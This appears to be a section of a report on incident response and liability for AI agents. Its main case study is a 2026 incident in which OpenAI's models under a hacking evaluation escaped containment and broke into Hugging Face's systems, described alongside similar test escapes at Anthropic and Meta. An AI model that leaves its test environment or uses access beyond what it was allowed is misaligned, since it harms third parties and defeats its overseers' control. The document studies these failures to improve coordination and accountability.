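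Conventional cybersecurity has emergency response teams that coordinate between companies. Reid and colleagues find that operators of open agent systems have no forum for acting together and no legal protection if they do. An operator that stopped a shared service to contain a fault might face claims from everyone who depended on it. Companies can share warnings voluntarily, but a company's most dependable protection is a hard limit on its own agent's spending.

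These recommendations are not based on a real joint response between delegated agents. The basic difference between the tiers is still convincing, because it follows from what each party can switch off. A firm should put less money at risk if it cannot expect help after an incident.

### How OpenAI and Hugging Face found the connection

In the best-documented incident between companies in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. This was not an ordinary A2A delegation, because Hugging Face had not offered to do a task for the agents. Hugging Face was closer to an outsider, although OpenAI was one of its customers. The case is still useful here because the two companies began investigating the same event without knowing it was the same one.

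OpenAI had early warnings. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI let the evaluation run. On 5 July, staff opened a security incident after an internal server failed, and they had rebuilt it by early the next day. This restored the service but did not fully contain the problem, as the timeline in OpenAI's technical report shows agents reaching the internet again on 8 July.

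The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. What the two companies then told each other and the public, mostly according to OpenAI's report, was as follows:

- On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident.
- On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July a monitoring alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests. It did not yet connect the alert with Hugging Face.
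- On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.
- On 21 July OpenAI publicly acknowledged its models' part in the incident.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI discovered it was responsible while asking for credentials to be revoked. The companies made the connection by comparing identifiers, which they could do only because OpenAI had kept the files. A shared task identifier would make the same comparison much easier for the building firm and the credit company.

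The case also shows why a notice period needs a clear starting point. OpenAI took ten days to notify Hugging Face if the count starts from the weekend of the break-in, as it does in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. It took about a day from the alert on 19 July, and nearly two months from the first warnings in May. For the credit company, a sensible starting point would be when any employee records a reasonable suspicion. If the period started only once the company was certain, it could gain time by investigating slowly.

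Early accounts were incomplete and partly wrong. The Record noted that the two companies initially gave materially different descriptions of how the agents got in. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that Hugging Face published a limited notice on 16 July and a detailed reconstruction on 27 July. On 30 July it corrected the reconstruction to clarify that the maintainers of the test OpenAI was using had not taken part. This is a good reason to mark each claim in a notice as confirmed or suspected, and to send corrections to everyone who received the original.

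OpenAI also reported the flaws in the server software to JFrog, the software's developer, and helped check the repairs. The credit company would have a similar duty to report if it traced its fault to a data supplier whose other customers were also at risk.

### How did they divide the blame?

*5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent by OpenAI. That leaves open whether OpenAI was careless. The security specialist Jake Williams, quoted by Tom's Hardware, called the escape a control failure. OpenAI accepted in its 26 August report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

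OpenAI also allowed an outside review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That excluded the warnings in May, the server failure on 4 July and the response after 19 July. The review could therefore establish much more about what the agents did than about whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner. If the building firm and the credit company appoint an examiner, they should set the period and the questions together.

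OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first treated the incident mainly as a security problem and later as a result of *misalignment*, in which models pursued their task in ways nobody wanted. How an incident is classified affects which staff respond. OpenAI is now specifying who may pause activity, isolate systems, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart. The two parties may not be able to rely on public reporting rules because, as Constantin points out, Europe's rules may not cover the internal model that OpenAI blames.

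Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during pre-release tests, Axios reports. Meta had outsourced its evaluations to Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. This was a testing contract rather than an A2A exchange, but one company was still giving work to another. In such a contract, the developer should answer for which tester it chooses and which model it hands over, and the tester should answer for keeping its test environment closed. The company whose systems the model enters has no contract with either. Whether the developer or the tester discovers the break-in first, it should warn that company immediately, without waiting to agree on whose mistake it was.

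### Sharing facts without admitting fault

CoSAI says that people start blaming each other almost immediately after an AI system causes harm. The credit company's engineer may want to write "our data was 26 months old" on the first afternoon, because the building firm can use that fact to stop other payments. The credit company's lawyers will worry that the sentence will appear in a claim for 100,000 euros. Its insurer may also object, since liability policies often forbid customers to admit fault without the insurer's consent.

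OpenAI faced this pressure in public. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that the company would publish its findings after a review with outside advisers, but gave no date. The full report came more than a month later. Affected companies need the facts they can use to protect themselves much sooner than they need an explanation, even when an event is complicated enough to justify a long investigation.

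Technical experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, assisted OpenAI's outside lawyers. Companies often have experts work through their lawyers, hoping that legal privilege will keep the experts' work out of court. This doesn't always succeed. In 2020 a US federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. The building firm and the credit company should therefore not rely on privilege to keep such a report secret, and it would not hide the underlying facts in any case.

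It is better for an incident notice to state facts and leave out legal conclusions. "The rating used accounts dated 26 months ago" helps the building firm, while "we were negligent" adds nothing it needs that day. The contract can say that sending a notice, suspending a service or correcting a fault is not an admission of liability. It should still let both companies use the facts as evidence, because otherwise a careless company could protect itself by putting everything in a notice.

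Some laws already limit how a party's response to an incident can be used against it. Under the Compensation Act 2006 in England and Wales, an apology or an offer of redress is not in itself an admission of negligence. US federal courts do not let claimants use a later repair to prove negligence. German law prevents the authorities from using a company's own data breach notice to fine it unless the company consents to that use.

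These protections reduce the cost of disclosing a fault, but hiding it may still be cheaper. Suppose that prompt disclosure costs the credit company 60,000 euros, the limit in its contract, and that a hidden fault has a 30% chance of being discovered. If concealment removes the limit, the company owes the full 100,000 euros when the fault is discovered, so hiding it costs 30,000 euros on average. To make disclosure the cheaper choice, the contract would need to charge more than 200,000 euros for a hidden fault that is discovered, which a court might refuse to enforce as a penalty, or reduce the cost of disclosure.

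The two companies could agree to reduce the payment to 25,000 euros if the credit company reports the fault on time. Disclosure would then be the cheaper choice for the credit company. The building firm would give up 35,000 euros of compensation, but in the timeline an early warning could save it from losing another 40,000 on the next advance. The discount makes sense only for faults the credit company reports before the customer does, because a customer who has already found the fault gains much less from the notice.

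The discount does not affect the shopkeeper. If she obtains the notice, she can use its facts in a claim against either company.
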